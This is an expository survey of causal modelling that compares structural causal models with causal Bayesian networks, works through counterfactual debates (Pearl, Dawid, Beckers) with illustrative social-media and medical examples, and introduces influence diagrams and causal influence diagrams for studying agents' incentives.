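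The election example from earlier has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose that half of all users see their post in an election week, with these illustrative numbers:

| | Share of posts that are political | Shift rate after an apolitical post | Shift rate after a political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 20% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Election weeks | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the platform showed everyone a political post, the shift rate would be the average of 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.6. But when the platform chooses posts as usual, four in five of the users who see a political post see it in an election week, so their shift rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. A network with the single arrow D → O can't give both rates, because its table for O has only one row for political posts. Reversing or removing the arrow doesn't help, because the post would then have no effect on O.

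The usual solution is to draw the shared cause as a node. Forré and Mooij allow networks to include latent nodes, which stand for unobserved variables. They prove that every SCM without cycles, including one whose variables share noise, has such a network with the same interventional predictions, and that every such network has a matching SCM.

They also show that the network needs latent nodes only for noise that affects at least two modelled variables. An analyst can sum the rest into the tables. In the original post example, both noise variables disappear this way, while the coin and the election have to stay. Yang and Bareinboim include only the modelled variables in the graph and draw a two-headed dashed arrow between any two whose noise is shared or correlated.

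Some definitions of an SCM also allow feedback loops, which causal Bayesian networks cannot have. Forré and Mooij give the example of an electrical resistor, where the voltage determines the current if a voltage source is connected, and the current determines the voltage if a current source is connected. If a coin flip decides which source is connected, no single causal Bayesian network describes the result. Everitt and colleagues exclude both shared noise and feedback loops from their SCMs.

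### Comparing models on the same variables

Whether one framework is a special case of the other depends on what we compare. In the simplest comparison, both models have the same variables, D and O, and the SCM has independent errors.

Neither class of models contains the other. A causal Bayesian network can give O a 0.6 probability of shifting after a political post. This is not a function from posts to opinions, so the network is not an SCM. An SCM fixes t, the share of users who would shift after either post, and no table contains that number.

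*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) uses "Bayesian network" for the graph alone, without the tables. It defines an SCM as a Bayesian network together with exogenous variables and functions. This may seem to make an SCM a kind of Bayesian network, but it only makes the graph one part of every SCM.

### Drawing the noise as nodes

The result changes if we include the noise in the graph. The post example then has four nodes:

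ε^D → D → O ← ε^O

The two noise nodes have ordinary probability tables. The table for O now has 20 rows, one for each combination of a post and a value of ε^O, and every entry is 0 or 1. With ε^O = 5, for example, the probability of a shift is 0 after an apolitical post and 1 after a political one.

Hammond and colleagues define an SCM this way, as a causal Bayesian network whose modelled variables have deterministic tables. They acknowledge that this departs from convention, but it saves them from stating their later definitions twice. In this sense, SCMs with independent errors are a narrow special case of causal Bayesian networks, since each modelled variable must have its own noise node, the noise nodes can't have parents, and the modelled variables' tables must contain only 0s and 1s.

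This classification is partly a formality. A causal Bayesian network has to give correct predictions for interventions on every node, which here includes do(ε^O=5). But Hammond and colleagues note that, by convention, noise variables can be neither observed nor intervened on, so no experiment could show that the network was wrong about them.

The requirement of 0s and 1s matters for counterfactuals because Pearl's three-step procedure fails without it, as a footnote in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) shows. Suppose that the noise U is always 1, that Y copies U, and that X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we observe X = 1 and change nothing, the probability that X is 1 should be 1. But the procedure gives 1/2, because it uses the observation only to update the distribution of U, and none of X's randomness comes from U.

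*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) also draws the exogenous variables as nodes, but it allows the other variables to have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so a model need not rely on hidden variables that may be unrealistic. This requires a different rule for calculating counterfactuals.

When the tables are deterministic, standard probability theory is enough to compute counterfactuals. For the user who saw a political post and shifted, we add two nodes, D\* and O\*, for the hypothetical world. We fix D\* at "apolitical" and let O\* depend on D\* and the same ε^O. Conditioning on what the user saw and did then gives a probability of 1/2 that O\* is a shift, the same as the three-step procedure.

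Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude from constructions like this that SCMs are sufficient for counterfactual reasoning but not necessary. An analyst can write one probability model that covers both worlds and choose which variables the worlds share. This seems right, though the analyst still has to supply the information missing from the tables on D and O. In the post example, the analyst supplies it through the 20-row table and the decision to give ε^O one node and O two nodes.

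### Comparing the questions each model can answer

A third way to compare the models is by what an analyst can find out from them, and by this standard SCMs do strictly more than causal Bayesian networks. Hammond and colleagues point out that an analyst can use an SCM to answer every question that a causal Bayesian network can be used to answer, because summing over the noise recovers the network. An SCM also gives a definite answer to the question about the user who shifted, while the network on D and O gives only the range from 0.5 to 1.

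Tables can answer some counterfactual questions too, so the extra questions are not simply the counterfactual ones. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* gives the example of average effects within a group. If users' age is a parent of O, the table for O shows how often users over 60 would shift after a political post, whichever post they actually saw. Following Pearl, the paper relates the boundary between the two kinds of model to the difference between general causes (do political posts change older users' minds?) and singular ones (did this post change this user's mind?).

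Forré and Mooij mention node splitting, a technique that helps to show what the network can and can't supply. We can split D into the post that the platform would have shown and the post that the user sees. The network can then supply the shift rate, 0.3 as before, for users who would have seen a political post but see an apolitical one, because each user still has only one reaction. It can't supply the probability that the same user would react differently to the two posts, because that involves two values of O for one value of the noise.

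An experiment can follow the same pattern. The platform could record which post it had chosen for each user and then show a random one. Yang and Bareinboim call this kind of design counterfactual randomisation. They define two new classes of network, CBN2.25 and CBN2.5, for the counterfactual distributions that such experiments can reach. Above these is the counterfactual Bayesian network, whose assumptions cover all counterfactual distributions, including those that no experiment can reach. Models higher in this hierarchy support more inferences, but their assumptions are harder to test.

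A causal Bayesian network can also give definite answers if we add a general assumption. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* proves that any such network can be converted into a compatible causal model that satisfies certain independence assumptions. Under these assumptions, quantities such as the probability of necessity have a single value, where the tables alone would give a range. But in the post example, any assumption that gives a single value also fixes t, so adding one is another way of choosing an SCM.

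### Three statements that seem to conflict

These comparisons help to make sense of three descriptions of the difference that look incompatible.

Pearl called the difference "minute" in 2012 because he thought the choice depends on which question a modeller finds more natural when drawing the diagram. A modeller who asks what factors determine a variable's value will arrive at a structural model, while one who asks whether wiggling one variable would change the probability of another will arrive at a causal Bayesian network.

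The two questions usually lead to the same arrows, but they lead to different ones in the version of Pearl's clinical trial where treatment kills half the patients and saves the other half. Treatment is then a factor in every patient's outcome, but changing it leaves the probability of death at 0.5. So Pearl's remark is about diagrams and the effects of interventions, and he allows for exceptions even there.

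The Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI agents using causal models, calls SCMs strictly more powerful than causal Bayesian networks. It means that SCMs can answer more questions, in particular counterfactuals that compare what happened with what would have happened to the same user or patient. The group also sees a drawback in SCMs, because they require deterministic relationships that are often hard to establish in practice. Hammond, Fox, Everitt and Carey, who are members of the group, also worked on the paper that defines an SCM as a particular form of causal Bayesian network. The two claims are compatible because that definition puts the noise in the graph, while the group is comparing SCMs with networks that leave it out.

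Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who also count the noise variables as nodes, call SCMs a restricted class of Bayesian networks. In the same passage they say, as the Working Group does, that an SCM conveys more than a Bayesian network on the modelled variables alone.

| What we compare | Verdict | Who takes this view |
|---|---|---|
| The models themselves, on the same variables, with independent errors | Neither is a special case of the other | Follows from the definitions |
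| The models themselves, with independent noise drawn as nodes | An SCM is a causal Bayesian network whose modelled variables have tables of 0s and 1s | Hammond and colleagues; Mlodozeniec and colleagues, for Bayesian networks generally |
| Predictions about interventions, with independent errors | The two are interchangeable | Pearl, with rare exceptions for the diagram |
| All questions, including counterfactual ones | SCMs do strictly more | The Causal Incentives Working Group; Hammond and colleagues |
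| Predictions about interventions, with shared noise and the same variables | Some SCMs have no matching network | Follows from the coin example |
| Predictions about interventions, with shared noise and latent nodes in the network | The two are interchangeable if there are no cycles | Forré and Mooij |

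## When hidden noise variables are justified

An analyst can always turn a table into an SCM by adding noise, but the noise may not correspond to anything in the world. In the post example, ε^O could stand for a user's temperament, their mood that day and what they had read beforehand. Or there may be no further facts that determine how the user reacts, in which case ε^O is only a mathematical device. Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid have disagreed about this for a quarter of a century.

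### Pearl: chance reflects ignorance

In a 2000 paper that Beckers quotes, Tian and Pearl say that the noise in a study of people includes each person's physiology, history and mental attitude, and when and how they received the treatment. Together these factors determine the outcome, and the noise distribution summarises what the researchers don't know about them.

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, also argues that without counterfactuals, researchers could no longer ask whether an action caused a particular outcome. They would also have to give up much of mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the parts that travel along different paths. Pearl says that an analyst can derive all of an SCM's counterfactuals because its functions are deterministic.

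Pearl adds that functions match how people store causal knowledge, as a record of which variables "listen to" which others. A modeller deciding whether to draw an arrow from X to Y asks whether Y depends on X for some individual once everything else about that individual is fixed.

The argument about lost questions gives researchers a reason to want noise variables, but it doesn't show that the variables exist.

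### Dawid: decisions need only the tables

Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, starts with someone who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. They need one probability distribution for how long the headache will last with aspirin and another for how long without. They assign a loss to each duration and choose the option with the smaller expected loss. Whatever losses they assign, the only probabilities they need are those two distributions.

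The platform's best choice also doesn't depend on t, the share of users who would shift whichever post they saw. Suppose that showing a political post adds 2 to the platform's payoff and each shift in opinion subtracts 10. The expected payoff is 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −4 for a political post and −0.3 × 10 = −3 for an apolitical one, so the platform should show the apolitical post.

A function would add content that the decision doesn't need and that data can't settle, as with t. Dawid calls the noise in such models "somewhat imaginary" and points out that if the noise had to be observable, the models would apply only where the world is completely deterministic.

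In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) develops this approach into a general foundation for causal inference. In response, Pearl (2022) objects that Dawid's diagrams have to contain causal assumptions from the start. Dawid accepts this in his reply, and says that he and Pearl essentially agree about how to represent interventions. They still disagree about counterfactuals, where Dawid thinks SCMs face "unresolvable ambiguities". He asks why the error variables, and nothing else, should keep their values in the hypothetical world, and says he has never seen anyone justify this for a particular application.

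In a comment on Dawid's 2020 paper, Shpitser (2022) doubts that causal inference is mainly about decisions, since many studies aim to establish a scientific relationship. In his reply, Dawid calls this a fair point but says it applies equally to the rival frameworks. Shpitser's point also does little to support hidden noise, because a study can use the tables alone to establish that political posts change opinions.

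The harder cases for Dawid are questions about the cause of something that has already happened, such as whether a company's product made a particular person ill. These questions often arise in court. In 2014, Dawid accepted that some form of counterfactual logic seems unavoidable in answering them, but argued that people underestimate how hard they are to model.

### What independent errors assume

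In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) object specifically to the assumption of independent errors. They argue that it is untestable, that it imposes far more constraints than most purposes require, and that it leads to answers that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could provide.

Suppose we add clicks to the post example, and they depend on both the post and the opinion. Opinion has four response types and clicks have 16, so making the two noise variables independent takes (4 − 1) × (16 − 1) = 45 equations. An experimenter could test four of these by showing users a post, recording their opinions, then setting the opinions from outside and counting clicks. Each combination of post and assigned opinion tests one equation. The other 41 concern what the same user would do in situations that can't occur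 together, such as seeing only a political post and seeing only an apolitical one.

The number of untestable equations grows very quickly, because a yes-or-no variable has 256 response types with three yes-or-no parents and 65,536 with four.

These equations can determine nested counterfactuals, which set one variable to the value it would have had under a different intervention. An example is how often users would click on a political post if each had the opinion they would have had after an apolitical one. Suppose that users who see a political post click on it with probability 0.2 if their opinion stays the same and 0.5 if it shifts. With independent errors, the answer is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29.

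An experimenter could show everyone a political post, shift the opinions of a random 30% of users, and also get a click rate of 0.29. But that rate answers the original question only if the users who would shift after an apolitical post are typical in how they respond to political ones. If we keep the four testable equations and drop the other 41, the answer could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Richardson and Robins say that independent errors conflict with the principle of "no causation without manipulation". Their own models constrain only what would happen under one set of interventions at a time.

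Pearl's 2022 article rejects the idea that causes have to be things people can manipulate. The moon causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. The article doesn't discuss independent errors, but Pearl defends independence in a passage from *Causality* that Beckers quotes. He argues that if two variables depend on a common hidden cause, the modeller can add that cause to the graph. This works for causes the modeller knows about. However, no experiment could detect a common cause that affects only the 41 untestable equations, so the modeller could never confirm that the graph included every common cause.

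### A realistic model that still contains chance

Beckers looks for a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. Like Dawid, he rejects noise variables that don't correspond to anything real. Like Pearl, he thinks that counterfactuals can have definite probabilities. His proposal applies to models that meet two conditions:

- **The model is realistic.** Every variable, including the noise, stands for a property that we understand and know to exist. Every combination of the variables' values also has to make sense.
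- **The model is causally complete.** Once we know the values of the exogenous variables, no cause outside the model carries further information about the variables inside it. This is stricter than including every common cause, because it also covers causes that affect only one variable.

Pearl assumes that a modeller can always extend such a model until only the noise is random. Beckers gives a counterexample. In a simplified version, a system has three possible states, 1, 2 and 3, and no finer description of it exists. The outcome Y equals the state. A modeller records only whether the state is 1. If it is, Y must be 1, and if it isn't, Y could be 2 or 3.

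To turn this into an SCM, the modeller needs a noise variable, W, to distinguish 2 from 3. The noise variables in an SCM are independent, so W must be able to take either value even when the state is 1. But then there would be two versions of state 1, which contradicts the assumption that no finer description exists. The modeller could avoid this by giving W the value "not applicable" whenever the state is 1, but then W would no longer be independent of the recorded variable.

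Beckers uses a similar example against Pearl's defence of independent errors. Let X be a random whole number from 1 to 100, and let two outcomes both equal X. If the modeller records only whether X is at most 40, this recorded cause can't explain why the two outcomes always match. Any noise variable that explained the match would be unrealistic for the same reason as W.

An obvious objection is that the modeller should have recorded the state, or X. Beckers replies that this advice doesn't help without an independent way to tell which variables are the right ones. He admits that the examples assume a most detailed level of description exists, but he doubts that anyone could show that it doesn't.

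The examples refute Pearl's general assumption, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. Beckers's remarks about vague concepts seem more relevant to that question. Nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as "inflation" or "civil war", so there may be no detailed deterministic model for these concepts to summarise. A shift in someone's political opinion could well be another such concept.

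### Beckers's rule

For models that meet both conditions, Beckers treats a variable's potential outcomes, one for each combination of its parents' values, as independent. In the opinion example, this means t = 0.18, so a user who shifted after a political post would have kept their opinion after an apolitical one with probability 0.7. Pearl's approach gives a range from 0.5 to 1 for this probability. Beckers describes such probabilities as "entirely unbounded" under Pearl's approach, but that is true only for some tables.

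Before the user sees anything, each row of the table describes what could happen. Once the user has seen a political post and shifted, we know how the process in the political row turned out, so we change the probability of a shift in that row from 0.6 to 1. The process in the apolitical row never ran. If the model is complete, no hidden fact about the user links the two rows, so the apolitical row stays at 0.3.

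Gelman and Mikhaeil's example of Russian roulette, which Beckers discusses, makes this easier to accept. One gun has six chambers and another has seven. Each gun holds one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before firing. If someone dies using the first gun, we learn nothing about how a spin of the second would have ended, so they would have survived with the second gun with probability 6/7.

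People may be less like spinning cylinders. Suppose that half the users are open-minded and half are settled in their views, with these illustrative shift rates:

| | After an apolitical post | After a political post |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded users | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Settled users | 0 | 0.3 |
| All users | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The averages are the same as before. But a user who shifted after a political post is now open-minded with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If we apply Beckers's rule within each group, the probability that the user would have kept their opinion after an apolitical post is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. So 0.7 is correct only if nothing about the users matters apart from the post they saw, which is hard to believe about real people.

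Beckers proves that the rule gives the same answers to all counterfactual questions as the method in Galhotra and Halpern's *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, which also treats the rows of a table as independent. Dawid himself suggested a similar independence assumption in 2000 for models that include every relevant factor, which supports Beckers's description of the proposal as a compromise.

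Beckers's theorems show that the rule and his own earlier method agree about what would happen under a single intervention, whatever the evidence, and about standard quantities such as the probability of necessity. This is narrower than the equivalence he claims, because the two can differ when a question combines several counterfactuals. For example, suppose a user saw an apolitical post and kept their opinion, and we want the probability that, after a political post, they would have shifted and also not have shifted. The new rule gives 0, which is correct if the question is about one hypothetical world. The earlier method treats the two parts as separate claims and multiplies their probabilities, giving 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

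Beckers acknowledges that the proposal applies only when the Markov condition holds, meaning that the joint distribution factorises along the graph. The example with the numbers from 1 to 100 shows that even a realistic model can violate this condition, and Beckers doesn't know how to extend the rule to such cases. Completeness is also very hard to establish. The main exceptions are systems that people have built, such as computer programs (including AI systems) and some manufacturing processes.

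### Counterfactuals without determinism

*Causality in the human niche* gives a different argument that determinism isn't necessary. It argues that SCMs support counterfactuals because their noise is unobserved. A causal Bayesian network with unobserved variables can also support them, even if its tables contain probabilities between 0 and 1. The analyst applies Pearl's three steps to the unobserved variables.

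We can test this on the open-minded and settled users by treating temperament as unobserved. After we observe a political post and a shift, the probability that the user is open-minded rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If we then set the post to apolitical, the probability of no shift is 0.55, the same as under Beckers's rule.

However, as an earlier example showed, the three steps don't update any chance that remains in the tables. If we leave the post unchanged, they give a probability of only 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 that the user shifts, although we know that the user did. Beckers's rule avoids this by also updating the row that actually operated. So unobserved variables let evidence about an individual affect a counterfactual, but an analyst who leaves chance in the tables still needs a rule for how to treat it.

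### Counterfactual spaces

*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) makes that rule part of the model by assigning a probability to every pair of outcomes, one from the actual world and one from the hypothetical world. The two worlds can be independent, match perfectly or fall anywhere in between.

Their simplest example is a fair coin. If all four combinations of heads and tails have probability 0.25, the hypothetical toss is a new toss. If heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 0.5, it is the same toss. Another example concerns patients with a 90% chance of survival:

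| | Survives in the hypothetical world | Dies in the hypothetical world |
|---|---|---|
| Survives in the actual world | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dies in the actual world | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A patient who actually survived would also survive in the hypothetical world with probability 0.89/0.90, or about 0.99. The patient's underlying health is the same in both worlds, but some other sources of chance differ.

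This example involves no intervention. Park and colleagues treat counterfactuals and interventions as separate ideas, whereas Pearl treats counterfactuals as a step beyond interventions. To combine the two, Park and colleagues specify how each intervention changes the joint probabilities, and require that an intervention in one world has no causal effect on the other world.

In their example, a student skipped a revision class and failed an exam. The probability that this student passes is 0.2 in a hypothetical world where we observe them attending, and about 0.24 in one where someone makes them attend. For a student who attended and passed, the probability of passing in a hypothetical world where someone makes them attend is about 0.91. In an SCM it would be 1, because all the noise would stay the same.

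Park and colleagues show that their framework includes SCMs as a special case. It also clarifies Dawid's question about why only the errors should stay the same, because the modeller has to specify how much the two worlds share. But the framework doesn't determine how much they share. In the opinion example, someone would still have to choose t, and experiments on users could settle its value no better than before.

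### Deciding in practice

Whether hidden noise variables are justified depends partly on who built the system. Suppose the platform tests its software on simulated users, whose program reproduces the shift rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The programmer could have done this in at least two ways. The program might draw one random number between 0 and 1 and produce a shift if the number is no greater than the post's shift rate. Or it might draw two numbers in advance, one for each kind of post, and use the one that applies. The outputs look the same, but the two programs give different counterfactuals, and anyone who reads the code can tell which program was used.

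The analyst should next check whether the program recorded its random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its apparently random numbers. With the seed, the analyst can rerun the program with the other post and see what happens. The noise is then as real as any other part of the system. The analyst must make sure that both runs use the same random number for the same purpose. If the code for political posts draws an extra number, all the later draws will shift by one, and the runs will share less noise than intended.

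The answers for a user who saw a political post and shifted would be:

| What the analyst knows | Probability that the opinion would have stayed the same after an apolitical post |
|---|---|
| Simulated user, with code and seed | 0 or 1, found by running the program again |
| Simulated user, one random number for both posts, seed lost | 0.5 |
| Simulated user, a separate random number for each post, seed lost | 0.7 |
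| Real user, with temperament as above and no other relevant causes | 0.55 |
| Real user, with only the table | 0.5 to 1 |

Beckers applies his approach to large language models, which choose each piece of text at random using probabilities they have calculated. He regards the random number generator as an implementation detail and would usually ignore it. That seems reasonable for questions about how the model behaves in general. But if an investigator wants to know whether a particular run would have caused harm with a different prompt, and the generator's seed is available, ignoring the seed would discard the best evidence.

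People have no random seed, so a useful test is whether the modeller can say what the noise variable represents. Temperament passes because researchers can define it, try to measure it and add it to the graph, but "whatever else determines the user's reaction" fails. Pearl wrote in 2011 that a noise variable of this kind could stand either for a person's identity or for their relevant characteristics. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez replied that these are very different. A name only labels a person, while using characteristics that fully determine their reaction assumes that such characteristics exist. If the modeller has only the label, it is safer to keep the probability table for decisions and give a range for counterfactuals.

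## Influence diagrams and how much causal information they carry

The models so far have assigned probabilities to the platform's choice of post, as if it were a chance event. But a platform usually picks posts to get something it wants, such as clicks. An influence diagram leaves the choice unspecified, so an analyst can work out which option serves the decision-maker best.

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which uses probability and utility theory to help people and organisations make decisions. Ronald Howard, James Matheson and colleagues recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006) that analysts first used them in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. There were too many scenarios to draw the usual decision tree, which has a separate branch for every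 sequence of choices and events. In *Influence Diagrams*, from the early 1980s, Howard and Matheson present the diagram as formal enough for computers to process and simple enough for people without technical training.

### Nodes, information links and the best policy

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node:

- A chance node is a variable that the decision-maker doesn't choose. It has a table of probabilities given its parents.
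- A decision node is a variable that the decision-maker chooses. It has no table.
- A utility node gives the decision-maker's payoff.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, so the decision-maker knows the value of the parent variable before choosing. An arrow into a chance node means that the chance variable's probabilities may depend on the parent.

Suppose the platform earns 1 for each click. Half of its users are interested in politics, and the platform knows which ones. The example leaves out opinions. Every user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.3. Interested users click on a political post with probability 0.6, and uninterested users with probability 0.1. The diagram has arrows from interest and post to clicks, and an information link from interest to post.

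A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from the observations. There are four policies here that don't involve randomising:

| Post for interested users | Post for uninterested users | Expected clicks per user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | Apolitical | 0.30 |
| Political | Political | 0.35 |
| Political | Apolitical | 0.45 |
| Apolitical | Political | 0.20 |

The third policy is best. An analyst can find it by picking the better post for each kind of user separately, without listing all four policies. Once the platform has a policy, the decision behaves like any other variable. The earlier assumption that the platform shows political posts half the time was also a policy, in which the choice is random and doesn't depend on the user.

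### Why the arrows need not be causal

To find the best policy, we only need the probabilities of the outcomes under each policy, and several graphs can give the same probabilities. Suppose that half the platform's users are over 60, and that 70% of these older users and 30% of younger ones are interested in politics. The natural arrow runs from age to interest, but we could also draw it from interest to age, with a table in which 70% of interested users and 30% of uninterested ones are over 60. The choice of post doesn't affect age or interest, so the two diagrams give the same joint distribution under every policy, and the same posts are optimal in both.

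As with the reversed network for posts and opinions, the two would differ only if we used them to predict the effects of interventions, here on age or interest. An ordinary influence diagram doesn't support such predictions, because an arrow between two chance nodes only has to represent probabilistic dependence. The analyst puts the chance variables in some order, not necessarily from cause to effect, and gives each one enough parents, from among the earlier variables and the decisions, to make it independent of the rest.

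David Heckerman and Ross Shachter set out to add the missing causal information in three papers, the most detailed of which is *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). They start by objecting that Pearl's approach takes the idea of an intervention for granted. Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes a person happy, and we give them a large sum that they know is stolen. For someone who doesn't care where money comes from, this is an intervention on wealth alone. For most people, the theft would also affect their happiness directly. So we need to know some of the causal relationships before we can tell what counts as an intervention.

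### Responsiveness

Heckerman and Shachter instead build on Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which a decision-maker chooses an act, and the act and the state of the world together determine the consequence. The decision-maker is uncertain about the consequence only because they are uncertain about the state of the world.

A variable is responsive to a decision if, in at least one possible state of the world, different choices would give it different values. For example, suppose someone bets on a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know the bet. If the coin is going to land heads, betting heads wins and betting tails loses, so winning is responsive to the bet. But the probability of winning is 1/2 either way, so an ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning. The same was true of Pearl's clinical trial, in the version where treatment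 determined whether each patient died but left the death rate unchanged.

Ordinary diagrams can also contain an arrow where there is no direct influence. In Heckerman and Shachter's main example, a doctor recommends for or against a drug, the patient takes it or doesn't, and the patient is cured or isn't. The advice affects the cure only through whether the patient takes the drug. But suppose a gene affects both how patients respond to advice and how they respond to the drug. Patients who take the drug against advice will tend to differ genetically from those who take it on advice, so the advice carries information about the cure even when we know whether the patient took the drug. If the diagram omits the gene, it needs an arrow from advice to cure.

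Heckerman and Shachter define causes in a way that avoids both problems. A set of variables C causes a variable x, with respect to the available decisions, if any two choices that lead to the same values of C also lead to the same value of x, and no smaller set has this property. Taking the drug is a cause of the cure with respect to the doctor's advice, because the advice can change whether the patient recovers only by changing whether they take the drug.

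Under this definition, every causal claim depends on which decisions are available. The gene isn't a cause of anything with respect to the doctor's advice, since the advice can't change it. It could become a cause if we added a decision about gene therapy. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter count this as an advantage, because a decision-maker doesn't have to find a causal explanation for every dependence in the model.

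### Mapping variables and canonical form

To answer counterfactual questions, Heckerman and Shachter move the randomness out of every variable that the decisions can affect and into mapping variables, whose values are response types. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, the mapping variable for lung cancer has four values: cancer only if they continue, cancer only if they quit, cancer in both cases, and cancer in neither case.

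An influence diagram is in canonical form if it meets two conditions:

1. Every chance variable that is responsive to the decisions is a descendant of a decision.
2. Every chance variable that is a descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents.

The remaining chance variables, including the mapping variables, can keep ordinary probability tables and can depend on one another.

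Howard developed an earlier version of this form to calculate the value of information. Before deciding, a smoker can't learn whether their decision will lead to cancer, but they could learn something about the mapping variable from a test of how susceptible their lungs are to smoke. Such a test is worth at most as much as knowing that variable exactly.

We can do the same calculation for the platform from the previous section, which gains 2 from showing a political post and loses 10 if the user's opinion shifts. Its best option was an apolitical post, with an expected payoff of −3. If it knew the user's response type, it would choose as follows:

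| Response type | Probability | Best post | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shifts | t | Political | −8 |
| Shifts only after a political post | 0.6 − t | Apolitical | 0 |
| Shifts only after an apolitical post | 0.3 − t | Political | 2 |
| Never shifts | 0.1 + t | Political | 2 |

The expected payoff rises to 0.8 − 8t, a gain of 3.8 − 8t. The gain is 1.4 if t = 0.3 and 3.8 if t = 0. So without knowing t, the platform can choose its post but can't work out how much it should pay to learn a user's response type.

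### Converting the medical example

The conversion of the doctor's problem to canonical form goes like this.

1. **List the possible states of the world.** For each recommendation, the patient may or may not take the drug and may or may not recover, which gives four outcomes. With two recommendations there are 4² = 16 states. In four of these, the advice changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether they take the drug. Heckerman and Shachter rule those out, which leaves 12.
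2. **Find the responsive variables.** The doctor's advice can affect whether the patient takes the drug and whether they recover. It can't affect the gene.
3. **Add a mapping variable for taking the drug.** Its values are complier (follows the advice), defier (does the opposite), always taker and never taker.
4. **Add a mapping variable for recovery.** Its values are helped, hurt, always cured and never cured. For an always taker, no advice could reveal whether the drug helped or the patient would have recovered anyway. Heckerman and Shachter therefore add a second decision, which can set whether the patient gets the drug or leave the matter alone. Giving the drug secretly would qualify if the drug has no placebo effect. If it works only as a placebo, secrecy would itself affect recovery.
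5. **Make the responsive variables deterministic.** The advice, the second decision and the first mapping variable determine whether the patient takes the drug. This and the second mapping variable determine whether they recover.
6. **Decide how the remaining chance variables depend on one another.** Here the gene has arrows into both mapping variables, which are independent of each other given the gene.

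Heckerman and Shachter give no probabilities, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that the gene has two equally common variants, A and B, and that nobody is a defier or is hurt by the drug.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Always taker | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never taker | 0 | 0.6 |
| Helped | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always cured | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Never cured | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Now suppose the doctor recommended the drug, and the patient took it and recovered. Would the patient have recovered if the doctor had advised against it? To answer this, Heckerman and Shachter use a form of the twinning described earlier. They copy only the decisions and everything responsive to them, so both worlds share the gene and the mapping variables.

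Half of all patients would take the drug on advice and recover. This group is made up of patients with variant A (40% of all patients) and patients with variant B (10%). If the doctor had advised against the drug, the always takers in the group (8% of all patients) would still have taken it and recovered. The compliers in the group would not have taken it, and only those who are "always cured" (18% of all patients) would have recovered. The probability that a patient in the group would still have recovered is therefore (0.08 + 0.18)/0.5 = 0.52.

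### Is canonical form as expressive as a structural causal model?

Heckerman and Shachter prove that Pearl's structural equations are a special case of canonical form. If every variable has its own decision that can set it to any value or leave it alone, and there are no other decisions, conversion to canonical form produces one deterministic equation per variable, with the mapping variables as the noise. They also argue that a modeller can rewrite any canonical-form diagram as structural equations, adding hidden common causes where the mapping variables are dependent. They conclude that the two forms are equally expressive but that canonical form is more efficient.

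The medical example shows what "efficient" means here. Canonical form needs 13 probabilities, one for the gene and, for each gene variant, three for each of the two mapping variables. Structural equations with independent noise need 31, because the gene becomes an input to the functions for taking the drug and for recovery. Each function then has two yes-or-no inputs and 16 response types, which require 15 probabilities, and the gene requires one more.

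Everitt and colleagues reply that canonical form supports counterfactual reasoning only downstream of decisions. This matters for the 18 extra probabilities, which describe how the same patient would have reacted with the other variant of the gene. Suppose we ask what share of compliers with variant A would also have complied with variant B. Even if the gene's arrows are causal, the table above only narrows the answer to between 0.25 and 0.5. A structural causal model gives an exact figure, but the modeller has to supply that figure.

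So the two forms are equally expressive only if the modeller can keep adding decisions. If the model included a decision that changes the gene, canonical form would require whether the patient takes the drug and whether they recover to depend deterministically on the gene, and the model would need the 18 probabilities again. With the doctor's decisions alone, canonical form needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out counterfactuals about the gene, which a doctor doesn't need in order to decide what to recommend.

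Researchers studying an agent's incentives may need to treat decisions as having causes, because they want to know how an optimal agent's decision would change if something upstream of it were different. This is the idea behind a response incentive, which a later section defines. Heckerman and Shachter's framework doesn't allow for this. They say that decisions can't have causes because the decision-maker controls them. In their papers, a variable is "responsive" if the decision affects it, whereas a response incentive concerns the variable's effect on the decision.

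Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, therefore require every variable except the decision to be a deterministic function of its parents and noise, whether or not the variable is downstream of the decision. They call the result a structural causal influence model and describe it as a successor to Howard's form.

### The causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram (CID) as a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node: decision nodes, utility nodes, and structure nodes for all other variables. Utility nodes have no children. The edges must reflect the causal structure of the environment, and edges into a decision show what the agent observes. In this 2021 paper, a CID is only a graph, and the functions and noise belong to the structural causal influence model described in the next section.

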